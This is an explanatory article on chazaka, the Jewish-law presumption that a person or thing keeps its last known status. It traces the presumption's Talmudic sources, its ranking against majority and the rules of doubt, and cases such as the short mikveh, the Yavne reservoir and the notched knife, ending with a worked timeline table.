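# Chazaka: the Jewish-law presumption that a status continues, and its use as a default under uncertainty

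## What the presumption of continuing status is

Chazaka is the Hebrew term in Jewish law for several kinds of presumption. The most widely used is the presumption that a person or thing still has its last known status until someone shows that it has changed. Rabbis apply this rule to food, ritual purity, marriage, priestly descent and other matters.

In a typical case, a woman from a non-priestly family marries a priest, which entitles her to eat teruma, the portion of produce that farmers give to priests. Her husband then goes abroad and no news comes. She may eat teruma while he is alive, but not if he has died and left her no children. The Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic law, allows her to go on eating it on the presumption that he is alive (Gittin 3:3). The same passage covers a husband who sends his wife a get, a bill of divorce, by an agent. Even if the husband was old or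 sick when the agent set out, the agent delivers the get on the presumption that he is still alive. The Steinsaltz Center's *Gittin 28a-b* (2016) explains that we do not assume that someone who was recently alive has since died. The presumption has limits, including for the very old.

*How Does Chazaka Operate?*, a lesson from the Israeli Talmudic academy Yeshivat Har Etzion, states the general rule that when a present status is unknown, Jewish law presumes the last known one continues until there is concrete proof otherwise. The rule favors neither permission nor prohibition. Rav Huna, a third-century Babylonian rabbi, applied it in both directions to a single animal (Chullin 9a). Eating from a living animal is forbidden, so the meat is presumed forbidden until the slaughter is known to have been correct. That knowledge changes the default, and the meat is then presumed permitted until someone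 learns of a defect that made the animal a treifa, one whose meat is forbidden even after correct slaughter.

Islamic law has a similar rule, istishab, under which a state of affairs counts as continuing until evidence of a change appears.

### Who speaks in the sources

The rule has no single author, and rabbis have argued about it for some eighteen centuries. Editors completed the Mishnah about 200 CE. The Gemara records later rabbis' discussions of the Mishnah, and the two together form the Talmud. References such as "Chullin 9a" give a tractate of the Talmud and the side of a leaf. The early authorities (Rishonim) wrote from about the 11th to the 15th century. They include Rashi, the standard commentator on the Talmud; Maimonides, who codified the law; Nahmanides; and the French and German glossators whose notes are called Tosafot. The later authorities (Acharonim) followed. One of them,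 Rabbi Shimon Shkop, is especially important here because he devoted a whole part of his book *Sha'arei Yosher* to chazaka.

Rules for acting in doubt were new when the first of these texts appeared. Halbertal (2020), in *The Birth of Doubt*, found no discussion of them in the Dead Sea Scrolls, Philo, Josephus or the other surviving non-rabbinic legal material of the period, and only a few very specific cases in the Bible. He distinguishes two ways of dealing with an uncertain fact. A court can try to learn more, for example by questioning witnesses, or it can treat the information it has as final and decide what to do on that basis. The priest's wife needs the second approach because she has no witness to question, and the presumption gives her a way to act.

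### Three meanings of the word

The root of the word chazaka has to do with taking hold, and the legal uses have drifted some way from it. In his entry *Ḥazakah* in the *Encyclopaedia Judaica*, Menachem Elon distinguishes three:

- an act by which a person acquires property;
- possession as proof of ownership;
- a presumption that some fact or state of affairs exists.

Unlike an act of acquisition, which changes who owns property, possession as proof is only evidence of who already owns it. If a man has held a field undisturbed for three years and says that he bought it and lost the deed, the court believes him because, as the fourth-century rabbi Rava explained, buyers do not usually keep their deeds for longer than that. If he says only that nobody ever objected, his claim fails, however long he has held the land. In Roman law, by contrast, two years of possession could create ownership.

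Only the third meaning, the presumption of fact, is the subject here, and it too covers a family of rules. The main kinds are these:

- Prior status: a husband who was alive when he left home counts as alive now.
- Typical behavior: a borrower who claims to have repaid a loan before it fell due needs proof, because people do not usually pay early.
- Repetition: an ox that has gored three times counts as a habitual gorer.
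- Established reputation: a woman whom everyone knows as a certain man's wife can count as his wife in law, without testimony to the marriage.

Writers do not all sort them this way. The early twentieth-century Jewish Encyclopedia's *Ḥazaḳah*, for instance, puts repetition and human nature under one heading. Some presumptions are also hard to place. Rabbis presume that an ordinary person is fit, meaning decent and law-abiding. Avraham's *Lesson 32* reports that many authorities treat this as a prior status, because the person was fit at birth or on reaching adulthood and so remains fit. Others treat it as an estimate of what people are generally like.

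The label matters because these presumptions rest on different grounds. Borrowers seldom pay early, which is a reason to doubt a borrower who claims to have done so. Knowing that a pool was full last month is a much poorer guide to whether it was full yesterday, if something has since given cause for doubt. Avraham goes further, holding that the earlier state is no evidence at all about the disputed change. From here on, "chazaka" alone means the presumption of prior status, whose full Hebrew name is *chazaka de-me'ikara*.

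### Physical status and legal status

The presumption can apply to a physical or a legal status. Physical status (*chazakat ha-guf*) is the earlier condition of the thing itself. If a woman was a virgin and it is uncertain whether she has since had intercourse, her body is presumed not to have changed. Legal status (*chazakat ha-din*) is the earlier classification, such as pure or impure, permitted or forbidden, married or single. Avraham's example is an impure person who immerses in a mikveh, a pool for ritual immersion, that may not have been valid. Because the person was impure before immersing, they are still considered impure.

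Presumptions about physical status and legal status often support the same ruling. In the case of the priest's wife, the physical status (her husband is alive) and the legal status (she may eat teruma) both favor her. In the case of the get, the two presumptions conflict. Suppose the husband has no children. If he died before the agent arrived, the divorce came too late, and his widow is bound to his brother under the law of levirate marriage. If her old legal status were presumed to continue, she would remain forbidden to other men. The Mishnah instead presumes that her husband was still alive, which makes the divorce valid and frees her to marry.

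Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Iyun in Gittin* collects several explanations for this. Shkop argues that one must look for the source of the doubt, which is whether the husband is alive. The wife's status follows from the answer, so once a presumption settles that question, nothing is left for a presumption about her status to resolve. Others say, for instance, that delivering a get, even a doubtful one, already weakens the wife's earlier status.

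The early authorities ranked the two on the basis of a dispute about skin disease. A white patch makes a person impure if it came before the white hair in it, and leaves him pure if the hair came first. When nobody knows the order, the first opinion in the Mishnah is that he is impure, but Rabbi Yehoshua declares him pure. The Gemara explains that Rabbi Yehoshua relies on the presumption about the body (Ketubot 75b). Tosafot assume that a presumption of impurity weighed against it, since otherwise there would be nothing new to learn from the case. On that reading, the presumption about physical status overrides the one about legal status. The inference depends on a detail that Tosafot supply, though several commentators accept the result. It also ranks only these two presumptions. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, the rabbis set no definite rule for conflicts between presumptions in general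 and left the court to judge which was weightier.

### The ordinary rules of doubt

The presumption's effect is hard to see without the other rules it works alongside. A doubt (*safek*) is an unresolved question of fact or law. As a fallback, Jewish law decides a doubt strictly if it concerns Torah law, which the rabbis trace to the Bible or to what Moses received at Sinai, and leniently if it concerns a rabbinic enactment. Meat that might be forbidden by the Torah therefore may not be eaten, but meat that might be forbidden only by a rabbinic enactment may be.

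These are rules of last resort. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Safek Sefeika (I)* puts witnesses first, followed by grounds such as majority, the last known state and assumed patterns of behavior. The distinction between Torah law and rabbinic law decides the matter only when all of these are missing.

Majority (*rov*) is the rule that a doubtful case is treated like most cases of its kind. In the standard example, nine of ten butcher shops are kosher, and someone who finds meat in the street, knowing only that it came from one of the ten, may eat it. Koppel (2003), in *Resolving Uncertainty*, compares this with a count of equally likely outcomes and distinguishes it from majorities based on general experience, such as that most children grow up to be fertile. The rule has exceptions. For example, a customer who bought the meat in one of the ten shops and forgot which may not eat it, although the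 proportions are the same. If there are only two shops, one kosher and one not, meat found in the street is a plain doubt because there is no majority to follow.

Koppel ranks prior status below majority. He calls it a default, a tie-breaker used when no more substantial rule is available. On the accepted view, a majority defeats it.

Disputes over money follow a separate rule, since strictness toward one party is leniency toward the other. Whoever wants to take money from the person holding it must bring proof, and even a majority is generally not enough. The Gemara first offers a verse for this rule, but Rav Ashi objects that no verse is necessary, because the person in pain goes to the doctor (Bava Kamma 46b).

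All of this concerns doubt about facts. When the facts are clear but the law itself is in doubt, several later authorities refuse to use the presumption at all. *Mishneh LaMelekh*, a commentary on Maimonides' code, gives the best-known argument, which is that we cannot learn which laws Moses received at Sinai from the fact that a man was pure yesterday.

### One case with the presumption and without it

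A mikveh is valid only if it holds at least 40 se'a (an ancient measure of volume) of water. Suppose someone measures a pool on Monday and finds enough. On Thursday an impure priest immerses in it, and workers then drain it. On Friday someone questions whether the pool still held enough water when the priest immersed, but nobody can measure it now. The priest wants to eat teruma, which he may do only if he is pure.

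Without the presumption, he would have little to go on, because there are no witnesses to the water level on Thursday and no majority bears on this pool. The fallback rule would then apply. Because the purity requirement is Torah law, the doubt would go against him. He would have to immerse again elsewhere before he eats, and any teruma he has touched since Thursday would also be in doubt.

Under the presumption, the pool that was full on Monday counts as full on Thursday, so the immersion was valid and the priest may eat. His earlier impurity does not change this, because the doubt about him comes only from the doubt about the pool, which the presumption settles.

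The result changes if nobody ever measured the pool. The pool then has no established status to carry forward, but the priest was already known to be impure. He stays impure, as he would under the strict rule for doubts in Torah law. Nahmanides thought this overlap explained why the Gemara looks for a biblical source for the presumption. He argued that where the presumption leads to strictness, people would have had to be strict anyway, so the source is needed for cases where it permits what the ordinary rule of doubt would forbid.

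## The quarantined house and other grounds for the rule

The Gemara derives the presumption from Leviticus 14:33-38, which describes how a priest inspects a house for tzara'at. Older translations call this condition leprosy, but in the Bible it affects houses and clothing as well as skin. An owner who sees something like a mark on his wall reports it to a priest. The priest has the house emptied, so that its contents do not become impure too, and then inspects the walls. If he finds greenish or reddish patches that look deeper than the surface, he goes out to the entrance of the house and quarantines it for seven days, then inspects it again.

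A patch on a house must also reach a minimum size. In *Defilement by Leprosy*, a part of his code, Maimonides sets this at two gris (split beans) side by side. Such a patch is about as wide as the space in which six body hairs grow, and twice as long as it is wide.

### From the verse to the rule

At Chullin 10b the rabbis ask how we know that a thing is presumed to keep its earlier status. Rabbi Shmuel bar Nachmani, in the name of Rabbi Yonatan, derives the rule from the verse in which a priest leaves a house before quarantining it for a mark on its wall. The quarantine is valid only if the mark is still full size when he imposes it, and the mark could have shrunk since he turned to leave. He quarantines the house without going back to look, so he must be entitled to treat the mark as it was when he last saw it.

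Rav Acha bar Ya'akov, a Babylonian rabbi, objected that the priest might have walked out backward with his eyes on the mark. He would then have known its size, and the verse would not prove anything about marks that nobody can see. The debate that follows, which Hadran's *Chullin 10* gives in Hebrew and English, is largely about how a priest may leave a house.

Abaye had two replies. Walking out backward is not what the Torah means by going out, and a mark behind the door would be hidden however the priest walked. He also could not open a window to see it, because the Mishnah forbids opening windows in a dark house to inspect a mark (Nega'im 2:3). Rava answered both points. The Torah also says that the High Priest "goes out" on the Day of Atonement, and according to the Mishnah he left the Holy of Holies backward, facing the ark (Yoma 52b). The ban on opening windows applies only until someone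 has established that there is a mark, and after that the priest may open one to look at it.

The Gemara then cites a baraita, a teaching from the period of the Mishnah that was not included in the Mishnah, and introduces it as contrary to Rav Acha. The baraita uses the wording of the verse to determine where the priest should stand. He may not go home and impose the quarantine from there, since he must go "to the entrance of the house," and he may not stop under the lintel, since he must have left the house entirely. He therefore stands just outside the doorway. If he does go home first, the quarantine is still valid, even though he cannot see the mark from there, whichever way he was facing when he left.

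Rav Acha answers even this at the top of 11a. A row of men could stand between the two houses and report that the mark is unchanged. In the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, each man tells the one next to him.

The discussion ends without anyone refuting the row of men, and the Gemara turns to the source for following a majority. Ohr Somayach's *Chullin 9-15*, a lesson from a Jerusalem yeshiva, still takes the Gemara to have accepted the proof, and the way the Gemara introduces the baraita supports that. Rav Acha's reading is also harder to accept by this point, since it needs a row of men passing messages, which neither the verse nor the baraita mentions.

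### What Rav Acha rejected

The early authorities disagree about what Rav Acha rejected. Rashi and Rabbenu Gershom (c. 1000) thought he rejected the rule itself, which would mean that a priest must see the mark when he imposes the quarantine. Harush (2021), in *Be-geder chazaka*, infers that in their view nobody would follow a presumption if the Torah had not introduced it. Nahmanides and two later Spanish authorities, Rashba and Ran, thought Rav Acha accepted the rule and objected only to this proof of it.

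On their reading, he needs another source. Samuel Edels, a Polish commentator of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries known as Maharsha, proposed that this source was an oral tradition Moses received at Sinai. The Jewish Encyclopedia attributes this claim to rabbis of the Gemara, but nobody in the passage makes it. Avraham finds the proposal forced for that reason, and adds that most early authorities do not ascribe such a view to Rav Acha. Harush cites Nahmanides and Rashba for it as well as Edels, so the idea may be older than Edels.

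The choice of source affects how far the rule extends. If the rule is a bare decree, rabbis should apply it only to cases like the one in the verse. If it has a reason, they can apply it wherever that reason holds.

### How much the house can prove

Nahmanides thought the presumption needed a source only where it leads to leniency. The quarantined house looks like a poor source for leniency, because there the presumption leads to strictness, with the priest shutting a house that may be pure.

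Tosafot, whose comment Harush quotes, found lenient results in the case as well. If consecrated food becomes impure because of the house, the priests burn it, and a person who enters the Temple while impure from the house brings an offering. Burning the food and bringing the offering would both be wrong if the house were pure.

Their other example comes from the end of the week. Suppose the mark measured four gris when the priest last saw it and three when he came back. He declares the house pure because the mark shrank during the quarantine. But if the mark had already shrunk to three while he was walking out, then it stayed the same all week, and the house would need a second quarantine. He can declare the house pure only by presuming that the mark was still its full size when the quarantine began.

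Harush adds that the verse sets out the normal procedure for quarantining any house, and in that procedure nobody worries that the mark has shrunk. This makes it hard to read the case as an unsure priest taking a precaution.

Nahmanides' point also seems to assume that the Torah itself requires strictness in cases of doubt, which is disputed. Shilat (2026), in *Shitat ha-Rambam be-safeka de-oraita le-chumra*, sets out Maimonides' view that the Torah permits what is only doubtfully forbidden and that the rabbis added the strict rule. If Maimonides was right, the presumption would need a source when it leads to strictness rather than leniency, because it would then go beyond the Torah's own treatment of doubt. The house would be a direct precedent.

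A further difficulty is that the priest has no particular reason to think the mark has shrunk. Engelman (2021), in *Hagdarat ha-safek ve-yesod din halicha achar chazaka*, distinguishes such cases from those in which an event has cast doubt on the earlier status. Tosafot asked whether the house proves anything about the second kind, for example when a slaughterer finds a notch in his knife after using it. They answered that it does, because the presumption holds even if the priest finds a smaller mark on the seventh day, which is a serious reason to wonder about its size on the first.

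Joseph Trani, a rabbi of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries known as Maharit, thought the house proved less. He argued that a mark that is smaller today may have shrunk only today, so its size now doesn't really cast doubt on its size a week ago. He contrasted this with a woman who accepts money in a doubtful betrothal. The doubt has already weakened her status as a single woman, and he would not rely on that status to let her marry someone else. The later work *Avnei Milu'im* cites Tosafot against him. If Trani was right, the verse supports the presumption only where there is no real cause for doubt, and the presumption needs another basis where there is.

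The size of a mark is a physical status, and later authorities disagree about whether the verse can also establish a presumption of legal status, for instance that an impure person is still impure. *Chelkat Yoav* and the responsa collection *Chut HaMeshulash* say that it cannot, because the presumption of legal status is weaker. Shkop agreed that it is weaker but thought it could still be learned from the house. He argued that once the Torah has established that an earlier state can settle a doubt, there is no reason to restrict this to physical states. His argument depends on the two presumptions working in the same way, since establishing a stronger presumption does not by itself establish a weaker one.

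### The argument that possibilities have no end

Maimonides found a reason for the rule in a different passage, about nazirites. A nazirite vows to abstain from wine, cutting his hair and contact with the dead. Corpse impurity normally cancels the days he has counted, but not if nobody knew about the corpse, an exception the rabbis trace to Sinai.

In Mishnah Nazir 9:2, a man goes down into a pool in a cave, and people later find a corpse embedded in the floor. If he went in to cool off, he is pure. If he went in to purify himself from earlier contact with a corpse, he is still impure. Either way, he keeps the status he came with. The Mishnah adds *raglayim la-davar*, literally "the matter has feet," meaning there are grounds for it.

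According to Avraham, Maimonides takes these words in his commentary as the reason for following presumptions in general. If people acted on every possibility there would be no end to it, so an established state stands until something clear removes it. In his commentary *Tosafot Yom Tov*, the seventeenth-century rabbi Yom-Tov Lipmann Heller argues further that anyone who says a thing has perhaps changed can equally say that perhaps it has not, so nobody could ever settle anything. He connects this with the idiom that possibilities have feet and keep on walking.

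Ovadiah of Bartenura, a fifteenth-century commentator, read the phrase more narrowly, as explaining only why the exception for unknown corpses helps a nazirite who was pure and not one who was already impure. Heller objected that on this reading the phrase adds nothing to what the Mishnah has just said.

The laws of Passover, when Jews must remove all leaven from their homes, contain a similar argument. Someone who has searched his house need not worry that a weasel has since dragged leaven in from another one. If he had to, he would also have to worry about other courtyards and other towns, and the matter would have no end (Pesachim 9a). The argument applies only to worries that nothing has prompted. As Engelman recounts, the Gemara infers that the house does need a search if someone saw the weasel take the leaven.

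That limit is a problem for Maimonides, because there is a corpse in the cave floor. Avraham raises this objection himself. Without some trust in established facts nobody could function, since one could always ask whether a man is his father's son. But once there is a real reason for doubt, Jewish law already has rules for it. A court could apply the strict rule for doubts in Torah law and treat the bather as impure. He would have to purify himself again, which is a nuisance, but it would not leave every question unsettled.

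Avraham replies that the rules of doubt apply only when no reasoned way of deciding is left. Here there is one, because whoever asserts a change must give a reason for saying so. He compares this to the burden of proof in money disputes, which Rav Ashi accepted without a verse, although holding money does not prove that it is yours. He argues that a court should likewise change a person's status only as far as it has to. This is a legal reason, and it is not evidence of what happened in the cave. He accepts that the chance that the earlier state continued may be no better than even.

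This is Avraham's own reconstruction, and he acknowledges that Maimonides and Heller do not give this reason explicitly. The comparison with money is also imperfect. Leaving the money where it is makes sense because a court has no cautious option in a money dispute. In the bather's case, it can take the cautious option of treating him as impure. Avraham gives a good reason for keeping an earlier status when there is nothing else to go on, but he gives less reason for preferring it to caution, and Nahmanides thought a verse was necessary for that.

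The argument explains several things that the verse leaves open. Rav Acha could have rejected the proof from the house and still kept the rule because he found it reasonable, even without a tradition from Sinai. The argument also makes the question about legal status easier, since the bather's purity or impurity is itself a legal status and the Mishnah applies the presumption to it directly.

Avraham's account also suggests where the presumption should stop. After a slaughter that may have been faulty, the ban on eating from a living animal no longer applies, but the separate ban on badly slaughtered meat might. Rashi carried the presumption over from the first prohibition to the second, but Yeshivat Har Etzion notes that many authorities disagreed. Their position makes sense on Avraham's account, because the animal's state has certainly changed and the presumption can no longer be justified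 as leaving things as they were.

Avraham explains doubts about the law itself in a similar way. *Mishneh LaMelekh* argues that the presumption does not apply to them because a man's earlier purity is no guide to the law. Avraham replies that it is no guide to whether the man touched a corpse today either, so the argument would also rule out the presumption for facts. One of the explanations he offers instead is that the law was already unsettled before the case arose, so leaving things as they are means leaving the doubt in place and deciding the case by the ordinary rules.

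## Dating a change that is discovered late

Sometimes, unlike in most of the cases so far, the change is certain and only its date is unknown. For example, someone measures a mikveh and finds less than the required 40 se'a. The pool was full at the last measurement, so it fell short at some point in between, and people have been immersing in it all that time. The presumption that a pool stays full until someone shows otherwise gives no clear answer here, because the pool is now known to have fallen short. Common-law courts face the same difficulty when they date a missing person's death, as do AI researchers in the stolen-car problem, where the task is to work out when a parked car disappeared.

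### The pool that turned out to be short

The Mishnah rules strictly that everything people purified in the pool is retroactively impure, whether the pool is in a private or a public place (Mikvaot 2:2, Sefaria translation). It mentions the place because rabbis ordinarily treat a doubtful impurity in public as pure, but here they do not. Maimonides adds that the ruling reaches back to the last time someone measured the pool and found it full (*Immersion Pools*, Chapter Ten).

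The ruling covers only severe impurity. A person who immersed because of a lighter impurity, such as from eating impure food, is pure despite the doubt. Maimonides explains that these lighter impurities are rabbinic, so the lenient rule for rabbinic doubts applies. Rabbi Yose disagreed, holding that anything presumed impure stays unfit until someone knows that it has become pure, even when the impurity is light. He also treated a pure person who may have become impure as still pure.

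In the earlier example, a priest immersed on Thursday in a pool that had been full on Monday, and workers then drained it. He could rely on Monday's measurement. If someone had measured the pool on Friday and found 38 se'a, the priest would have been impure, although that measurement would not have shown how much water the pool held on Thursday.

### Two weaknesses

The Gemara explains the ruling in a discussion of menstruation, which raises the same problem. Menstrual blood makes a woman impure, and she passes the impurity to teruma and other pure food that she touches. When she finds blood, she may already have been impure for some time. The Mishnah on Hadran's *Niddah 2* records three opinions about a woman who has no fixed cycle:

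- Shammai: she is impure only from the moment she finds the blood.
- Hillel: she is impure from her last clean examination, even if that was many days ago.
- The Sages: she is impure from her last clean examination or from 24 hours before she found the blood, whichever is later.

Hillel and the Sages treat the woman's impurity before the discovery as only doubtful. Teruma she touched during that time may not be eaten, but it is not burned either. A woman with a fixed cycle who finds blood at the expected time is impure only from when she finds it.

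The Gemara first bases Shammai's opinion on the presumption that a status continues. The woman was pure, so she counts as pure until the blood appears. Hillel holds that the presumption does not apply when the doubt arises from the subject's own body, and a woman's body bleeds regularly.

According to the Steinsaltz Center's *Niddah Daf 2b*, Tosafot infer that Hillel needed this bodily reason. Without it, he would have treated the woman as pure up to the discovery, even though she is certainly impure now. Tosafot compare her case to that of a person who touched someone later found to be dead. Even the Sages consider the person who did the touching pure if people had seen the other alive the evening before. Learning that a status has ended therefore does not by itself cancel it retroactively.

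The mikveh ruling then looks inconsistent with both opinions. Shammai's opinion implies that the pool counts as full until someone finds it short. Hillel's implies that the immersed items are only doubtfully impure, but the Mishnah treats them as definitely impure, so people must burn any teruma that touched them.

The Gemara replies that an impure person who immersed can be presumed to have stayed impure. One could equally presume that the pool stayed full, so the Gemara adds that the pool is short "before you," meaning now. But the woman's blood is also there now. Her bleeding may have only just begun, but the pool may also have only just fallen short. The Gemara then suggests that water drains away little by little, which makes an old shortage likely. It drops this argument as well, because blood can also come little by little.

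The Gemara's final answer distinguishes the two cases by how many facts count against each person. The person who immersed has two against him, because he was impure before and the pool is now short of water. The Gemara calls this *tartei le-re'uta*, two weaknesses. The woman was pure before, so only the blood counts against her.

Neither weakness is enough alone. The priest who used the drained pool had also been impure, but his earlier impurity did not matter because nobody had found the pool short. Counting weaknesses explains how the rulings fit together, but it does not date the shortage. It is also unclear why two facts that leave the date open should together produce a definite impurity.

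Hadran's *Niddah 3* sets out other reasons the Gemara gives for Shammai's opinion. One is that a woman would have felt any earlier bleeding, and another is that the blood would have come out at once. Rava suggests instead that Shammai feared husbands would keep away from their wives and fewer children would be born. The Gemara notes that if Shammai relied on what a woman feels or on how blood flows, his opinion does not conflict with the mikveh ruling, so the count is needed to reconcile the two only if he relied on the presumption.

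The Gemara also counts two weaknesses in a looser sense. If someone finds a dead creeping animal in an alley, pure items that were there are considered impure retroactively to the last time someone inspected or swept the alley. The Gemara compares this to two weaknesses because the animal could have come from the alley or from elsewhere. These are two possible origins of the impurity, whereas the two weaknesses in the mikveh case are an earlier status and a present defect.

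### Wine that turned to vinegar

A baraita describes a man who sets aside the wine in one barrel as teruma for other wine that he owns. He checks the barrel from time to time, because vinegar cannot serve as teruma for wine, and one day he finds that it has turned to vinegar. The barrel counts as having certainly held wine for three days after he last found wine in it, so the other wine he exempted in those days remains exempt. The status of any wine he exempted after that is doubtful.

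This follows Hadran's translation, which has the "first" three days. The word "first" is in brackets in the Hebrew text, and without it the baraita could also mean the last three days before the discovery, when the barrel would certainly have held vinegar.

The barrel has the same two weaknesses as the mikveh. The other wine was not exempt before, and the barrel holds vinegar now. Yet the ruling in the baraita is doubt, while the ruling in the Mishnah is definite impurity. Rabbi Chanina of Sura explains that the baraita follows Rabbi Shimon, who also disagreed about the mikveh. He held that the immersed items are pure if the pool is in a public place. If it is in a private place, their status is doubtful, and people may neither eat nor burn teruma that touched them. The Gemara quotes this as part of the Mishnah, though Sefaria's text of Mikvaot 2:2 does not include it.

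The Gemara derives both opinions from the sota, a woman whose husband warned her about a particular man and who then secluded herself with him. Nobody knows whether she was unfaithful, but the Torah forbids her to her husband as if she had been, until she undergoes a rite at the Temple. The Sages treat the short pool the same way. When they call the impurity definite, they mean people must act as if it were. They do not claim to know when the water fell.

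Rabbi Shimon used the same comparison to reach a more lenient result. The law of the sota does not apply in public, so he was lenient about a pool in public. The Sages replied that a couple cannot seclude themselves in public, but a pool can be short of water anywhere. For a pool in private, Rabbi Shimon ruled only that the case was in doubt, because the grounds for suspicion were weaker than in the sota's case. Her husband had warned her and she had ignored him, but nothing comparable suggests that the pool was already short when people used it.

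In a second explanation, Rabbi Shimon compares leaving impurity with entering it. Someone who may have touched a source of impurity in public is pure, and Rabbi Shimon applied the same leniency to someone who may not have immersed properly. The Sages answered that the first man was pure to begin with and the second was impure, and a doubt should not change either man's status. Rabbi Yose's principle has the same basis.

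Rabbi Shimon seems right that the shortage is weak evidence of when it began. The Sages' answer is stronger on who should bear the uncertainty, since the person who immersed is the one claiming a change of status.

### The reservoir at Yavne

Rabbi Shimon also reported an actual case in which people in Yavne used a reservoir as a mikveh, presuming it was full, and then measured it and found that it held too little water (Kiddushin 66b). Greene (2023), in *You’re right and I’m wrong TB Kidushin 66*, calls the time when it was full T1 and the time of the later measurement T2. Rabbi Tarfon declared everything immersed between T1 and T2 pure, and Rabbi Akiva declared it impure.

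Rabbi Tarfon argued that the pool was presumed full and that nobody should declare it short because of a doubt. Rabbi Akiva argued that the person was presumed impure and that nobody should purify him because of a doubt. The two arguments have the same form, so neither could settle the dispute, and each rabbi then compared the case to that of a priest serving at the altar.

Rabbi Tarfon compared the pool to a priest who learns that his mother was a divorced woman, whom a priest may not marry. That priest is unfit to serve, but his earlier service remains valid. Rabbi Akiva compared it to a priest who turns out to have a physical blemish, whose earlier service is invalid. Rabbi Tarfon agreed to follow whichever comparison was closer.

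*Kiddushin, Daf Samekh Vav, Part 3*, a lesson from the Fuchsberg Center in Jerusalem, explains the two arguments Rabbi Akiva used to win his debate with Rabbi Tarfon. First, one witness is enough to disqualify a pool or a blemished priest, but proving that a priest's mother was divorced takes two. Second, a pool with too little water and a blemished priest are defective in themselves, while a divorced woman's son is unfit because of someone else. Rabbi Tarfon conceded and told Rabbi Akiva that whoever parts from him parts from life.

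The argument about witnesses concerns how to prove a defect and has little to do with when it arose. The argument about the defect itself is more relevant. It resembles Hillel's view that the presumption fails when the doubt comes from the thing's own body. A later rabbi, Abaye, connected the two arguments. He held that one witness is enough for a blemish because the witness can tell the priest to undress and then point to it. Still, a blemish visible today may have appeared yesterday. Rabbi Akiva gave a reason to stop relying on the earlier status, but he did not show that the pool was short of water when people used it.

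### The notched knife

The place of the defect also matters in slaughter. A notch in the knife makes the slaughter invalid. When a slaughterer finds a notch only afterward, the meat is forbidden if the hide of the neck notched the knife before the cut, and permitted if a bone notched it after the cut.

Hadran describes a dispute at Chullin 10a over an animal slaughtered with a knife that was later found to be notched. Rav Huna forbade the meat even if the slaughterer had spent the rest of the day breaking bones with the knife, because he held that an animal counts as forbidden until someone knows that it was slaughtered correctly. Rav Chisda permitted the meat in that case. He argued that breaking a bone certainly notches a knife, while cutting hide only might, and that a doubt does not override a certainty.

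Rava objected with the case of a person who immerses and later finds something stuck to his skin that would have kept the water off. Even if he has handled the same material all day since and it could have stuck to him then, the immersion does not count unless he is sure it was not there when he immersed. The Gemara answers that this person has a flaw on his own body, whereas the slaughterer found a flaw in the knife, not in the animal.

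For a bird, cutting either the gullet or the windpipe is enough for a valid slaughter. If the slaughterer cuts the gullet and then finds the windpipe out of place, without knowing whether it was displaced before or after the cut, the bird is forbidden because the flaw is in the bird itself.

Under the final ruling, if the slaughterer broke a bone with the knife after the slaughter, the law follows Rav Chisda and permits the meat. Otherwise, it follows Rav Huna and forbids it. Breaking a bone matters because it could have damaged the knife after the slaughter. The discussion of the pool mentions no comparable event.

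The dispute also affected practice. Rav Yosef once declared as many as thirteen animals forbidden after a notch was found in the knife at the end of the slaughtering. Rav Kahana required slaughterers to check the knife between animals, which limits how many a late discovery can affect.

### Physical status against legal status

The presumption that the mikveh was full concerns a physical status, while the presumption that the person was impure concerns a legal one. Many commentators hold that the presumption about physical status prevails when the two conflict. Their main proof is the case of the white patch and the white hair (Nega'im 4:11), in which Rabbi Yehoshua declares a person pure when nobody knows whether the patch or the hair came first.

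The Steinsaltz Center's *Ketubot Daf 75b* cites Tosafot, who quote the twelfth-century French rabbi Rabbenu Tam on where the opposing presumption of impurity came from. The person was already impure because of an earlier lesion, for instance from a boil or a burn, and the doubtful patch appeared before he was pure again. When the earlier lesion no longer mattered, only the doubtful one remained. His legal status was impure, but his body was presumed free of the new disease.

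Divrei Chaim's *safeik nega'im* (2009), a post on a Torah study blog, objects that the text mentions no earlier lesion, so the reader has to supply the whole situation. It also gives two other explanations of the strict opinion. Samson of Sens, another French commentator, held that the person is impure because the patch usually comes before the hair. On his explanation, the case need not involve a conflict between physical and legal status. Maimonides thought that the person is impure only out of doubt. The Chazon Ish, a twentieth-century rabbi, suggested that this is because the patch comes first often enough to offset the presumptions of purity, but not often enough to settle the matter.

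A further difficulty is that Bartenura's commentary, in *Mishnayos Negaim Perek 4 Mishnah 11*, states that the law does not follow Rabbi Yehoshua. If Rabbenu Tam is right about the dispute, the accepted opinion is the one that favored legal status.

Physical status has other support, however. Rabban Gamliel believed a woman who said that she was raped after her betrothal, although her husband said that it had happened before and that he therefore owed her less. Rashi explains that Rabban Gamliel put the presumption about her body above the husband's possession of the money, which is usually hard to overcome, and adds that the law follows Rabban Gamliel. But the case does not directly compare physical status with legal status.

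Shimon Shkop justifies the ranking with the same argument he made about the get, that once a presumption settles the source of a doubt, no doubt remains for a presumption about legal status to resolve. In the case of the skin disease, the source is whether the patch or the hair appeared first.

Avraham finds this puzzling, because Shkop also held that the presumption does not establish facts. If the presumption leaves the order of events unknown, it is not clear why it should take precedence. Avraham suggests that a physical change is more substantial than a legal one, so a stronger reason is needed to assume it. This is open to question, because water evaporates by itself, while a change from impure to pure normally requires someone to immerse.

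By Shkop's reasoning, the presumption that the mikveh was full should have settled the status of everyone who used it. It does so for the drained pool but not for the pool now short of water, because the shortage has weakened the presumption about the pool itself.

Tosafot noticed a similar problem in marriage law. A husband discovers that his wife has a blemish and claims she already had it at the betrothal, which would make the betrothal a mistake. Her body is presumed to have been sound then. But she has the blemish now and was single before the betrothal, so there seem to be two weaknesses, as in the mikveh case. One of the Tosafists answered that her status as a single woman does not count at all against a presumption about her body. This preserves the ranking but does not explain why the bather's earlier impurity does count.

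Rava dated a woman's blemish by where she was living when it was discovered. If she was still in her father's house, the blemish is presumed to have been there before the betrothal, and her father must prove otherwise. If she had moved to her husband's house, it is presumed to have begun there, and her husband must prove otherwise.

### A worked timeline

In an invented example, a pool holds 42 se'a on day 0 and 38 on day 30, and nobody measures it in between. One person immerses on day 5 and another on day 20, both because of severe impurity.

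| View | Immersion on day 5 | Immersion on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The Sages and Rabbi Akiva | Impure | Impure |
| Rabbi Tarfon, before he conceded | Pure | Pure |
| Rabbi Shimon, pool in a public place | Pure | Pure |
| Rabbi Shimon, pool in a private place | Doubtful | Doubtful |

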